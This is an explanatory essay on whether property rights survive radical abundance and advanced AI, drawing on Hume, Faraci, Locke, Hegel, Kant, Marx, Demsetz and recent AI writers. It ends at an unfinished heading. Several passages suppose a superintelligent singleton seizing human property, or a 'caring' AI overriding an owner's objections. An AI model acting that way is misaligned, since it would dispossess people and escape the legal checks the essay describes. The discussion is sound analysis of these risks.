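# Property rights, radical abundance, and whether AI should be built to respect ownership

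## What is a property right, and what would radical abundance change?

A property right is a socially recognised claim to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. Economists, lawyers and writers on AI disagree about what would happen to such claims if technology made most goods cheap and machines became more capable than their owners. One example illustrates most of the disagreement. Suppose a woman owns a house and some shares, recorded in a deed and a share register. Machines can make almost anything for the price of the energy and matter required, and AI systems do nearly all the work, including bookkeeping and policing. What purpose would her titles still serve if another house cost next to nothing? And who would honour them if the systems able to take her house were also the ones that would have to prevent its seizure?

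### What the owner has

A common analysis, which goes back to the jurist A. M. Honoré in 1961, treats ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised 2026) lists the usual rights over a tangible thing. The owner may use it within the general limits of the law, and everyone else has a duty to keep off it. She can license other people to do what would otherwise be trespass, as when she has friends to dinner, and she can transfer the whole title by gift, sale or will. These rights vary, so a landowner has less power to exclude people where walkers have a right to roam, and the owner of a historic building may live in it or let it but not demolish it. Some theorists instead describe property as a relation between a person and a thing, and even those who accept the bundle usually regard the right to exclude as its most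 important part. The bundle is useful here because it shows that an owner can lose one right and keep the others, as when a powerful AI system lets a homeowner live in her house for ever but prevents her from selling it.

Her shares are a harder case. On a narrow view, property covers only what a person can physically possess, which excludes shares. A broader view counts any right that can pass to another person, so her property includes whatever her creditors could claim if she went bankrupt. Disputes about wealth from AI are largely about shares, so they assume the broader view. But she can protect a physical possession by locking a door, whereas a share consists entirely of other parties' willingness to pay her a dividend and count her vote, and if they stop, she has nothing physical to protect.

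Even ownership of the house depends on other people more than it seems to. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a factory owner whose employees occupy the plant to keep it running against her wishes. Instead of fighting them herself, she calls the police, who evict them at public expense. Private ownership has always relied on the force of third parties in this way, and AI would change who those third parties are.

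The phrase "her property" can also refer to a legal title, a moral claim or a convention. Thomas Hobbes argued that the sovereign's authority creates property, which is roughly what a legal title is today. John Locke held that someone who works on an unowned thing gains a moral claim to it before any government exists. David Hume argued that property began as a convention, a norm that people in fact follow because each finds it worthwhile to leave the others' possessions alone if they do the same.

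Legal title, moral claim and working norm usually coincide, which is presumably why ordinary speech uses one word for all three, but they can also exist separately. A slaveholder's title had the support of law and custom but no moral claim behind it. People driven off their land may keep the moral claim after losing the other two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine a city whose laws assign most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. The mice would have legal title, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the humans would end up with almost all the power anyway, and with different laws. A prediction that property rights will "survive" AI could therefore mean several things, and the least reassuring is that only the record of legal title will survive.

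### Where abundance would come from

Radical abundance is a condition in which advanced technology makes most manufactured goods and most labour very cheap. In his book *Radical Abundance* (2013), the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted that a new kind of factory would produce far more of what people want at lower cost. He calls the method atomically precise manufacturing, known in earlier writing as molecular manufacturing. His outline of the method, *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), describes machinery that guides the motion of reactive molecules and builds progressively larger components out of them.

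*The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler and two co-authors, argues that this kind of manufacturing would be cheap by estimating each of its costs. Building a product should take about as much energy as burning the same mass of wood or coal releases, which would have cost around a dollar per kilogram at the electricity prices of the time. The feedstocks would be ordinary bulk chemicals such as methanol and ammonia, at tens of cents per kilogram. The equipment could make more of the same equipment, so it might cost only dollars per kilogram, and it would add little to the price because each kilogram of it would make a lot of product before wearing out. Almost no labour would be needed, because the basic operations are too small for people to perform. The price would therefore be close to that of energy and raw materials, and products "could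 be as inexpensive as potatoes". In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler later estimated about twenty cents per kilogram, with an adjustment for structural mass.

These calculations concern machinery that Drexler still described as prospective in 2013. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the proposals, listed among the claimed capabilities a doubling of capital stocks in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). Its investigators said they did not fully understand the meaning or significance of many of the applications. The 1991 chapter explicitly leaves the costs of design, regulation and insurance unpredicted because they depend on law and human taste.

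AI labour is the other proposed source, and it has had most of the recent attention. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain the mechanism in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Capital and labour have so far needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate capital, the return on each unit falls and wages rise, and capital's share of national income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. If robots and computers could do every job, additional robots would be useful without additional workers, and the share of income going to their owners would approach 100 percent as the robots multiplied.

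For the woman in the example, this affects the house and the shares differently. Trammell and Patel expect company dividends as a whole to rise. But a cheap house is about the worst kind of capital for profiting from automation, since it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from an ageing structure or from being near other people, and they think both will matter less. (They note that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture.) Her wage has gone, so the shares are now her whole income, and the deed may end up mattering to her mainly because the house is her home.

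Molecular manufacturing would lower the cost of making things. AI labour would also lower the cost of services and of design, one of the items the 1991 estimate left open. Either would still leave some things scarce, meaning that one person's use of them leaves less for others who want them. In *Abundance and Equality*, Mauritz Kop (2022) treats scarcity and abundance as the two ends of a continuum. He is about as confident as anyone that technology will erase scarcity in one industry after another, though he adds "but not everywhere or for everybody".

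### Three questions

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every task. Value alignment means building an AI so that its own aims match what people value.

The subject raises three questions. The first is whether property rights would last, which requires both that they still have a purpose and that powerful AI systems leave them in place. The second is whether the people who build such systems should make them respect property. The third is whether a rule to respect property could substitute for good values or is only one part of them.

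One of these answers can fail while another still holds. Suppose that houses cost next to nothing. The woman's deed would lose most of its economic purpose, since nobody would need the promise of ownership to get houses built. But she has lived in her house for thirty years. Jeremy Bentham thought that secure possession gives people "the power of forming a general plan of conduct", and the legal scholar Margaret Radin has argued that some possessions become bound up with the self. An AI system that demolished the house overnight and put up a better one would wrong her, and its designers would have good reason to forbid this even if the economy had no further use for property.

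Property might also persist without anyone designing AI to respect it, because AI systems found it convenient among themselves. But an AI with excellent values might not protect a person's shares. Simon Lermen (2026), in *On Owning Galaxies*, sees no reason why an AI with humanity's interests at heart would preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. Building an AI to be good and building one to keep people's portfolios safe may therefore be different goals.

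Writers came to these questions from different directions. Hume tied property to scarcity in 1739. Drexler began describing very cheap manufacturing in *Engines of Creation*, published in 1986 according to The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in, and advised caring more about whether the inhabitants keep the law than about what they value. The debate grew much larger in 2025 and 2026. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, raised the possibility that AI would change so much that ordinary property relations lost all meaning. Trammell and Patel asked who would own the wealth of a fully automated economy. Within the week, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Dos Capital* that they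 had assumed, without saying so, that everyone would keep respecting private claims of any size, even claims to galaxies. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) proposed in the *Virginia Law Review* that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue. Guive Assadi argued for something similar on different grounds in *The case for AI property rights*, and defended it in a long interview, Daniel Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026).

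### Four reasons to leave a house alone

Much of the disagreement about persistence comes from people having different motives in mind. Suppose an AI system could take the woman's plot and put it to good use for solar panels. Why might it not take it?

An AI might respect property because it fears punishment. Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict, so that a strong thief always faces someone stronger. Breaking the commitment takes a majority, which is hard to recruit in secret because each party approached risks punishment just for failing to report the plot. The parties don't have to be human for this to work, but there does have to be a stronger group to fear. Law therefore can't deter a singleton, meaning a single agent or united group that no rival can check.

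Even an AI that could take human property without being punished might prefer a world in which nobody does so. Assadi asks why the other forty-nine American states don't seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain partly because Americans care about Alaskans, but mostly because expropriation (taking property without the owner's consent, by force or by a change of law) would wreck everyone's trust in ownership, and the economy with it. An AI with assets would have the same reason to worry about being next, but only if other AIs would treat robbing a human as a precedent for robbing an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would, since nobody who watches a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that he is a thief. The Alaska case doesn't settle the matter,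 because Alaskans are plainly the same sort of owner as other Americans.

Its builders might instead have given it a rule of the kind philosophers call a side constraint, which limits how an agent may pursue its goals but is not itself a goal to be maximised. If stealing the woman's house prevented ten other thefts, an AI with the goal of minimising theft would have a reason to steal it, while an AI under a constraint against stealing would not. Unlike the two self-interested motives, a constraint could hold even for a singleton with nothing to fear and nobody to trade with. Whether it would hold depends on whether the builders succeeded in instilling the rule and whether it covers situations they never imagined.

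Finally, the AI might care about the woman. Replying to Hanson's claim that law matters more than shared values, Grace argued in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* that an AI that wanted you to have what you want would in principle be far better than one that merely traded with you. That seems right for the woman, but an AI can care about people without respecting their property rights. An AI that cared about her might move her out of a house with bad foundations over her objections, and one that cared about everyone might give half her shares to a neighbour who had none.

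## Do property rights lose their point when goods are plentiful?

David Hume made the classic argument that property rights lose their point when goods are plentiful. It appears in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and again, with a more vivid thought experiment, in the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Both versions work out what property is for by imagining conditions in which people would have no use for it.

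### Hume's argument

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume begins by distinguishing three kinds of goods a person can have. Nobody can take away her peace of mind. An attacker could ruin her health or looks but would gain nothing by it. Her possessions, however, can pass to someone else without losing their value, and there are never enough to satisfy everyone. People therefore fight over possessions, and in Hume's account they end the fighting by adopting a convention of mutual restraint. He calls keeping to this convention "justice", a much narrower use of the word than today's.

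Hume traces the convention of property to human character and the nature of external goods. People are selfish, and their generosity rarely reaches far beyond family and friends. Goods change hands easily and are scarce compared with what people want. Justice would become useless, he writes, if we "encrease to a sufficient degree the benevolence of men, or the bounty of nature", and he thinks either change would be enough on its own. Close friends and married couples already come near that degree of benevolence, and they share things without keeping accounts.

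In *Of Justice*, the third section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines that nature gives everyone whatever even the greediest person could want, without their having to work for it. The weather is so mild that nobody needs clothes, wild plants make delicious meals, and people spend their days on music, poetry and conversation. Kindness and friendship would flourish there, but nobody would think of dividing goods into mine and yours. If someone took a thing of mine, I could reach out for another just as valuable, so a rule against taking it would be "an idle ceremonial".

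Hume points out that people already treat some plentiful goods this way. Nobody owns the air, and a man wrongs no one however much of it he breathes. People in large, fertile countries with few inhabitants treat land the same way. Citing Genesis, Hume adds that a country may have property in water but not in land if water is hard to find and there is more land than anyone can use. This is his best example, because it shows people claiming what is scarce and leaving what is plentiful unclaimed, even when both are equally necessary. His general remark that nobody owns water looks dated now that utilities meter it and farmers go to court over it, but the change supports his argument, since people made those claims where water ran short.

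He then considers the opposite extreme. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize anything that will keep them alive, whoever owned it before. In a city starving under siege, nobody will die out of respect for a neighbour's larder. Even in milder shortages the authorities open private granaries without the owners' consent, and Hume asks whether anyone would call it criminal to divide bread equally in a famine, even by force. Property rules are therefore useful only between the extremes, where there is too little to satisfy everyone but enough that people do better by keeping the rules than by fighting. Abundance and desperation would each, in his phrase, "suspend its obligation upon mankind". (He adds that the rules also lose their use among parties so unequal that the weaker could never make the stronger regret a theft.)

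This argument requires supply to match everyone's desires, which go well beyond their needs. Yet in the *Treatise* Hume calls the love of gain "insatiable, perpetual, universal", and if that is literally true, no amount of production could satisfy it. The goods must also arrive without anyone's effort. Drexler's factories would not meet this condition even at twenty cents a kilogram, because someone would still have to provide the energy, feedstock and designs.

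The second condition matters because Hume argues later in the same section of the *Enquiry* that whatever a person produces by skill or industry ought to be secured to him, in order to encourage such work. This reason does not apply in the golden age, but only because nobody there makes anything. Plentiful bread, unlike air, depends on bakers continuing to bake, so the thought experiment does not show that property in bread would be pointless.

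### Faraci's three premises

The philosopher David Faraci returned to the question with nanotechnology in mind, and wrote most of his paper during a fellowship with a research group on nanotechnology and society. He wanted to know whether "matter compilers" that made food almost free would also make it wrong for anyone to own food. Faraci (2014), in *Do Property Rights Presuppose Scarcity?*, restates Hume's argument as three premises:

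1. Property rights are legitimate only insofar as they are necessary.
2. They are necessary only to avoid the injury that results when one party, and not another, uses or possesses a good.
3. The use of a certain type of good can cause such injury only if goods of that type are scarce.

If all three are true, property rights are legitimate only over scarce goods. Faraci calls a good scarce if it is rivalrous, meaning that one person cannot have it without preventing someone else from having it. He applies this test to types of goods, not individual items. Two people can't breathe the same molecule of oxygen, but there is enough oxygen that neither deprives the other. A cheap enough replicator would make the same true of chairs.

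Faraci accepts the first premise for the sake of argument. If rights are conventions, as Hume thought, then it seems fair to ask anyone who wants exclusive control of a good to give a reason. He doubts that injury requires scarcity. On some theories of property, an owner has a special relation to a particular object, so taking it injures her even if there are plenty of others like it. He also doubts that preventing injury is the only reason property is necessary. The United States Constitution, for example, allows patents and copyrights to promote progress in science and the useful arts. Whether or not that policy works, its rationale has nothing to do with whether one person's use of an idea injures another.

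A follower of Hume could object that the theories from Locke and Hegel about special relations to objects assume natural rights, which Hume rejected. Faraci grants this, but the objector then needs a further argument against natural rights, and many people who rely on the link between property and scarcity are libertarians who believe in natural rights. Faraci thinks these libertarians have generalised too quickly from air and water. Hardly anyone could have a special relation to a particular lungful of air, so air makes the link to scarcity look stronger than it is.

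One could rescue the thesis by stretching "scarce" to cover any object with a special meaning for its owner. Faraci doesn't much mind whether people do this, since either way an unlimited supply of a good does not by itself make it unjust to give someone exclusive rights over one particular item. That seems correct, but it leaves open which rights would still be justified under abundance. The answer depends on what each theory of property is meant to protect.

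### The grandmother's ashes

*On Relative vs. Absolute Scarcity*, a short blog post from 2013, offers a good test. Someone takes the urn that holds your grandmother's ashes and, when you complain, tells you not to worry, because his replicator can copy the urn and its contents down to the atomic level. Few people would accept the copy as compensation. The post explains that a type of thing can be plentiful while the particular matter someone cares about is not, and it makes the same point about a car you spent six months building. Suppose the urn belongs to the woman with the house and the shares. The rival theories of property all imply that the taking is wrong, but for different reasons, and those reasons differ in how much else they would protect.

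On Locke's theory, as Faraci summarises it, people own themselves and therefore their labour, and they come to own a thing by mixing their labour with it, as long as they waste nothing and leave enough for others. This fits the home-made car well, since the owner's six months of work went into that car and not into its replacement. It fits the ashes less well, because the woman made neither the urn nor its contents and presumably inherited them. A Lockean can still say that the taker stole from her, but he would say the same if the taker had swapped a mug, so labour does not explain why the urn matters more. The theory also has an odd consequence for an automated economy. If machines did all the work, there would be very little human labour left to create new titles, although the old ones would stand.

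Hegel held that a person must give her freedom some outward form to exist fully as a person, and that property is the first such form. He said that the point of property is not to satisfy needs, and later writers in this tradition have emphasised self-expression. On this view, the urn is part of how the woman lives as her grandmother's granddaughter. A warehouse full of identical urns would be irrelevant, because her claim to this one never depended on a shortage of urns. Hegel's followers can therefore explain the difference between the urn and the mug, which a Lockean can't. But their explanation supports ownership of some possessions much better than others, because few people express themselves through, for example, an index fund.

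Kant also based property on freedom, but in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797) he was concerned more with choice than with expression. To carry out plans, people must be able to count on things they are not holding. If someone snatches an apple from my hand, he interferes with my body, but if he takes one I have put down, he wrongs me only if the apple is mine. The man with the replicator made a decision about the woman's property that only she was entitled to make. He wrongs her however good the copy is, even if she never finds out, and he would wrong her in the same way by swapping a teaspoon. Abundance affects this theory less than the others, because being able to copy any object doesn't give anyone the owner's permission to take it. The theory does need public institutions, since Kant thought that claims to things remain provisional until a common legal authority settles them.

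The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein illustrates the Kantian view with a stranger who naps in your bed while you are at work, brings his own sheets and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing, yet most people still object. They could also object on grounds of privacy, or more broadly because they want control over their immediate surroundings. The man who took the urn had to enter the woman's sitting room, and to copy its contents atom by atom he had to examine them more closely than she ever has. A million empty houses elsewhere would not make either act more acceptable, and if anything would give the intruder less excuse for using hers. But privacy supports only a right to keep people out, which a tenant needs as much as an owner does. It gives no reason why the woman should be able to sell the house or leave it to her children.

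Hume can object even if the copy is perfect, because his golden age requires that the replacement be "equally valuable", and to the woman it isn't. A secret swap is harder for him to condemn, because if she never learns of it, nobody is worse off. His answer would probably come from a passage in the *Treatise* about a good man who returns a fortune to a miser. Hume thinks the act is right even though it does harm when considered alone, because property is useful only as a general scheme that people follow without judging each case separately. Similarly, outsiders can't tell which of the woman's things, like the urn, are irreplaceable to her, so the simplest workable rule is to ask before taking any of them. Hume's followers therefore have a reason to keep a rule against taking things without asking even in a world of replicators, because people still wouldn't know what matters to others.

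These arguments strongly support her owning the urn and, almost as strongly, the house. They give much less support for her owning the shares, because one share in a company is a perfect substitute for another, and she values them for the income and the votes. The income would be pointless if everything she might buy were free. Anything that still had a price would be scarce, so Hume's original argument for property would apply to it.

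### Plenty and common ownership

Socialists drew a more radical conclusion from abundance. Marx, in *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 notes on a draft programme for the German workers' party, divides communist society into two phases. In the first, the workers already own the means of production in common, and individuals can own only means of consumption. Society sets aside part of the product for replacing equipment, expansion, insurance, schools, health services and people unable to work. Each worker then receives a certificate for the hours worked and uses it to draw goods that took the same amount of labour to make. Marx thinks this way of distributing goods is still "bourgeois right", because it applies a single measure, labour, to people who differ. A strong worker receives more than a weak one, and a worker with several children has to support more people on the same amount.

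In Marx's account, society can distribute goods according to need only in a higher phase, when "all the springs of co-operative wealth flow more abundantly". Private ownership of factories has ended long before then, so plenty isn't what ends it. Plenty removes the need to ration consumption according to work, but only if people have also come to want to work for its own sake. Full automation would make his first-phase rule of distribution according to work fail for a different reason, since people whose labour nobody needs couldn't earn certificates for hours worked.

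In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, first published in 1971, the American anarchist Murray Bookchin (1986) argues that material scarcity supplied the historical rationale for private property, along with the patriarchal family, class rule and the state. He believed that the automatic machinery of his time had brought a post-scarcity society within reach, so that there was no longer "any social rationale for property and classes".

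More than fifty years later, private property still exists. This counts against the view that it will fade away as output grows, but not against Bookchin's view, because he expected that people would have to abolish it. "A century ago scarcity had to be endured", he wrote in a 1967 essay, which the online archive RevoltLib reproduces in part, and "today it has to be enforced". He warned against mistaking the preconditions of freedom for freedom itself, because the technology that makes plenty possible also gives the state new means of control.

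Bookchin answered critics who pointed out that many people still went without by arguing that scarcity includes the social relations that keep people insecure, as well as a shortage of resources. Hume thought that people invented property because goods were scarce, but Bookchin argued that goods can also stay scarce because of who owns the means of making them.

An example of Faraci's shows how this could happen. He imagines a machine that produces hamburgers at no cost, and one person who owns both the machine and everything it makes. Faraci devised the example for a different purpose, to answer Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian who argues that property in non-scarce things limits ordinary property. If I hold exclusive rights over a design for a wooden boat, you may no longer build that boat with your own wood. Faraci replies that this is a problem with owning ideas, since my owning an infinite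 pile of hamburgers doesn't limit what you can do with your property. He is right, but if you are hungry and I refuse to share, you face a shortage that exists only because I have the right to refuse. In Hume's golden age nobody is in this position, because nature provides for each person directly and no one owns the source.

If scarcity includes every social relation that makes people insecure, as this reply suggests, it becomes hard to say what would count as abundance or how anyone could show that it had arrived. Common ownership would not guarantee access either, because a committee in charge of the hamburger machine could refuse people just as a private owner could.

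There are also arrangements between full private ownership and none. Panichas (1983), in *Hume's Theory of Property*, points out that Hume's argument at best explains why a society needs some rules of ownership, not why those rules should establish private property. Under an alternative he calls trusteeship, a person may own a thing only if she needs it or has a use for it, and the community holds everything else. On his reading, Hume has to reject trusteeship because greedy people will stop grabbing only in exchange for a secure right to accumulate more later. Panichas answers that even an insatiable desire can give way to other desires, as when a hunger striker refuses food.

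This shows that trusteeship is possible, but it might not work. Hume could point to the religious enthusiasts who, by his account, tried holding goods in common and went back to separate property when selfishness returned. But his objection would be weaker under abundance, because people have less reason to hoard what they can replace at any time. Trusteeship would let the woman stay in her house with her urn. She would keep her shares only if living off them counts as a need.

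### Intellectual property as a test

We can test these arguments against experience with patents and copyrights. A copy of a song costs almost nothing to make and leaves everyone else's copy intact, yet the law still forbids people to copy it without permission. If property rights lapsed whenever a good stopped being scarce, copyright in recorded music should have been among the first to end.

The test doesn't remove scarcity entirely, because writing the song still takes time and talent. Copyright is supposed to pay for that work. This supports Faraci's point that exclusive rights can have purposes besides settling who gets a scarce object, but it doesn't show that such rights persist when they have no purpose at all.

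Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubts that copyright and patents serve even this purpose very well. *IP in a World Without Scarcity* (Lemley, 2015) argues that the Internet reduced the cost of producing and distributing content effectively to zero, that attempts to stop unauthorised copying failed, and that creativity flourished when the usual theory predicted a decline. Lemley expects new technologies to do the same for many physical goods. His evidence is suggestive, but production costs fell in the same years that enforcement weakened, so people may have created more because it was cheaper, and might have created more still if copying had been harder. AI systems that write, compose and design would provide a sharper test, since they lower the cost of the first copy as well as later ones.

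In *Faith-Based Intellectual Property*, Lemley (2015) argues that the evidence doesn't fully justify intellectual property in its current form, and that a growing number of scholars have responded by treating it as a moral end in itself. He is describing his opponents and considers the move a step backward, so others might describe it more kindly. But if a norm were outliving its purpose, we would expect this kind of shift, in which people keep the rule and look for another reason to have it.

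Property rules sometimes acquire another use when goods are plentiful. In his 2019 lecture *Intellectual Property Law and Post-Scarcity Society*, the legal scholar Barton Beebe calls intellectual property the one area of law designed at its core to maintain artificial scarcity amid superabundance. He predicts that people with plenty of everything will rely on it to set themselves apart from one another. In his earliest example, an American case from 1955, a company called Mastercrafters sold a $30 imitation of the Atmos clock, a $175 status symbol. No buyer thought the cheap clock was an Atmos, but the judge ruled against Mastercrafters anyway, reasoning that some customers would buy it for the prestige of having visitors mistake it for the real thing. Trademarks are usually justified as a way to stop sellers from misleading buyers, but here the trademark protected the clock's exclusiveness.

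Courts don't have to accept this. Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected Louis Vuitton's complaint about a cheaper watch with a similar flower pattern, partly because the price difference made it unlikely that anyone would buy the wrong one.

Hume's own writings help explain why a useless rule might last. He concedes in the *Enquiry* that people who have often done something for a reason tend to continue "mechanically" after they stop thinking about the reason. In the *Treatise* he adds that parents teach children to regard theft as shameful, that a reputation for honesty is valuable, and that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". He is explaining why people condemn thieves without first calculating the public interest, but the same habits could keep people respecting one another's titles long after abundance had made the titles pointless. Hume does ask whether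 anyone can conceive that an entirely useless separation of possessions would ever have become established, but that question is about how property begins, and a rule that needed a purpose to get started can continue without one.

Intellectual property also shows that a property law can remain in force after many people stop respecting it. Copyright stayed on the statute books while huge numbers of people copied music and films without paying. Copying a file is easy and hard to detect, and it leaves the owner with everything she had before, which probably made it easier for people to stop thinking of it as theft. Taking a physical object deprives the owner of it. People may therefore go on respecting ownership of urns and houses for longer than they did ownership of songs, even if replacements for all of them become equally cheap.

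## What would stay scarce if goods became cheap?

Under Hume's argument, property would still serve a purpose for any goods that stayed scarce. Cheap manufacturing could bring the price of the woman's house down toward the price of the energy and materials needed to build it, but the land under it could cost as much as before, or more, because no factory can make another plot in the same place.

### Goods that factories cannot multiply

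Drexler's cost estimates took the prices of electricity and feedstock as given, but those prices could rise if very many factories competed for both. Data centres already face this problem with water. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) cites a projection that American data centres will at least double their direct water consumption by 2028, with much of the construction in basins that were already short of water. The article argues that when a company makes production nearly free, the lasting profit often goes to whoever owns the scarce input.

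Computing capacity is an intermediate case, since people can build more of it but every chip takes matter to make and power to run. Each addition also stays useful, unlike additions to the supply of most goods. Trammell and Patel imagine a few people who own all the oases in a desert. If the owners keep digging new ones, the price of water falls so far that together they earn less than before. Computers that can do any job would not lose value in this way, because each additional computer is an additional worker. An economy could therefore keep building them until it ran short of energy.

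Land varies much more. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little value but think the very rich will bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. The beach is partly a positional good, one that people value for its rank or uniqueness, so producing more goods cannot supply everyone. If every house on a street doubles in size, there is still only one largest house. Unique objects such as the grandmother's urn are scarce because no copy shares their history.

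Human attention is limited because there are only so many people and so many hours in a day. Fortune argues that when every seller can generate the same offer, the valuable thing to own is the channel or AI assistant that decides what customers see. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that abundance would change which kind of scarcity matters, not make economics irrelevant. One of his examples is Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas per store and rolling back automation. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, among other things, with getting more customers to stay. Imas told Dwarkesh Patel that such goods belong to a "relational sector", where part of a product's value is that a human was involved. One coffee chain is weak evidence about a whole economy, but the mechanism is plausible, because a machine could write the same note without satisfying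 customers who wanted it to come from a person.

### When people start guarding things

Scarcity alone doesn't produce property. Harold Demsetz's *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) gives the standard account of what else it takes. A hunter who kills a beaver leaves fewer for everyone else but bears little of that loss himself, an example of what economists call an externality. If one family controls the hunting ground, the loss falls mostly on that family, so it has a reason to let some animals breed. But control requires people to agree on boundaries, watch them and confront intruders. Demsetz argues that property rights develop when the gain from making people bear such losses exceeds the cost of doing so. In symbols, a right should appear once *v*, the value of exclusive control, exceeds *c*, the cost of setting it up and enforcing it.

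His main example comes from the Montagnais, a hunting people around Quebec. Jesuit accounts from 1633–34 and 1647–48 contain no evidence of private landholding. People hunted for food and for the few furs a family needed, so overhunting did too little harm for anyone to bother preventing it. European traders then made furs valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, hunters were dividing into bands and giving each band an exclusive area about two leagues square. A writer in 1723 described them marking trees with their crests to keep their hunting grounds separate, and by the middle of the century the territories were fairly stable. Some families in the Labrador Peninsula divided their land into quarters, hunted a different quarter each year and kept a tract in the centre as a reserve.

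Private hunting territories didn't develop where enforcing them took more effort than it was worth. On the southwestern plains no animal had comparable commercial value, and the grazing herds wandered so widely that a hunter who spared an animal would probably lose it to his neighbours. Demsetz notes that wandering peoples generally treated weapons and pots as private property, since these took time to make and their owners could guard them while going about their day.

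Parts of this history are doubtful. *Savagery, civilization, and property IV* (2018), a post on a blog about the history of environmental law, points out that Frank Speck, one of the two anthropologists Demsetz relied on, argued that the hunting territories existed before the fur trade. The other, Eleanor Leacock, did link the territories to the trade. She was a Marxist who described her own work as polemic and wanted to show that commerce had corrupted an originally communist society. Her politics don't make her wrong, but the history is more contested than Demsetz's article suggests.

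The legal scholar James Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, adds that Demsetz misread the rule against trespass. A hungry man could kill beaver on someone else's territory, even every beaver in a lodge, as long as he didn't sell the fur. Beaver populations also fell sharply despite the territories, and the Hudson's Bay Company had to take its own conservation measures. Krier objects more generally that Demsetz never explains who compares the gains with the costs and persuades everyone to accept the new boundaries. Hunters who could cooperate that well could have agreed to hunt less instead. Katrina Wyman (2005), in *From Fur to Fish*, similarly argues that accounts in Demsetz's tradition neglect the role of the state.

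A community can also control a valuable resource without dividing it into private property. *Common Property Resources and Hunting Territories* (Berkes, 1986) describes how, among the Cree of Chisasibi on James Bay, a senior hunter called the beaver boss decides who may trap in an area and how many beaver they may take. Hunters there told Berkes that nobody can buy or sell land, and nobody may stop a person from taking what his family needs to survive. Rising value therefore seems to predict tighter control better than it predicts private ownership.

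When a good becomes more valuable, people have more reason to steal it as well as to guard it, so rising value doesn't always lead to stronger property rights. Berkes reports that commercial salmon fishing destroyed native systems of fishing rights across the Pacific Northwest and left the fish open to anyone. Bell and Parchomovsky (2009), in *The Evolution of Private and Open Access Property*, cite work by Daniel Fitzpatrick on poorer countries where some workable systems of control collapsed even though populations and resource values were rising quickly.

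### The theory in reverse

If people start guarding goods that gain value, they should also stop guarding goods that lose it, and the Black Death offers a test of this. It killed roughly a quarter to a third of Europeans within five years but left the land and buildings intact, so the survivors had much more land per person. *The Black Death and Property Rights* (Haddock and Kiesling, 2002) argues that some owners then stopped enforcing their claims even to land that could still produce something, because it no longer produced enough to be worth guarding. Communities went on using part of this land informally as a commons.

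As labour grew scarce, control over it became stricter and moved to the workers. A serf's lord had a claim on his work, and the lord's superiors had indirect claims. Scarcity made labour more expensive to waste, and a worker could supervise himself more cheaply than a lord could. Serfs therefore gradually gained rights over their own labour, despite laws meant to hold wages down. Automation would make labour plentiful again, but by the same logic it wouldn't restore the lords' claims, since nobody gains much from controlling work that a machine does for less.

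Claims can also lapse in part. Berkes reports that after colonisation depopulated parts of Oceania, individual and family fishing territories there disappeared, while the larger territories held by groups of villages survived. The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz (2010) also found that people surprisingly often abandon property that still has value.

The prediction that norms will lapse has a weakness, because AI would also make guarding cheaper. A norm should lapse only where exclusion costs more than it is worth, and both its cost and its value would be falling. Barbed wire made grazing land cheaper to guard, and Krier notes that it encouraged people to divide up open ranges. If sensors could track every spoon in a house for free, the owner might keep enforcing claims to spoons she would never miss. Owners can also change what they sell. Bell and Parchomovsky observe that when copying music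 became easy, record labels began selling single tracks online, which made illegal copying less attractive.

### How quickly growth uses up energy

Energy could become scarce even though the Sun supplies far more than people use, because steady growth in use would close the gap sooner than most people would guess. The world uses a little over 600 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun, or about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts in total. The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts.

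If energy use starts at *P*<sub>0</sub> and grows at a rate *g* each year, it reaches a level *P* after ln(*P*/*P*<sub>0</sub>) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years until use equals the sunlight reaching Earth | Years until use equals the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 310 | about 1,030 |
| 30% | about 35 | about 117 |

World energy use would match the sunlight that reaches Earth after about thirteen doublings, and the Sun's total output after about forty-four. Errors in the starting figures make little difference. If the world already used twice as much energy, it would reach both levels one doubling sooner, which is about 23 years at 3 percent growth.

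This arithmetic illustrates a limit and is not a forecast. World energy use has recently grown more slowly than 3 percent a year, and an economy can produce more value from the same energy, for example by using more efficient computers. Drawing energy from other stars would not remove the limit. A further thousand years of growth at 3 percent would require nearly seven trillion times the Sun's output. By then, ships travelling at almost the speed of light could have reached only the roughly ten million stars within a thousand light years.

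### The race for unclaimed resources

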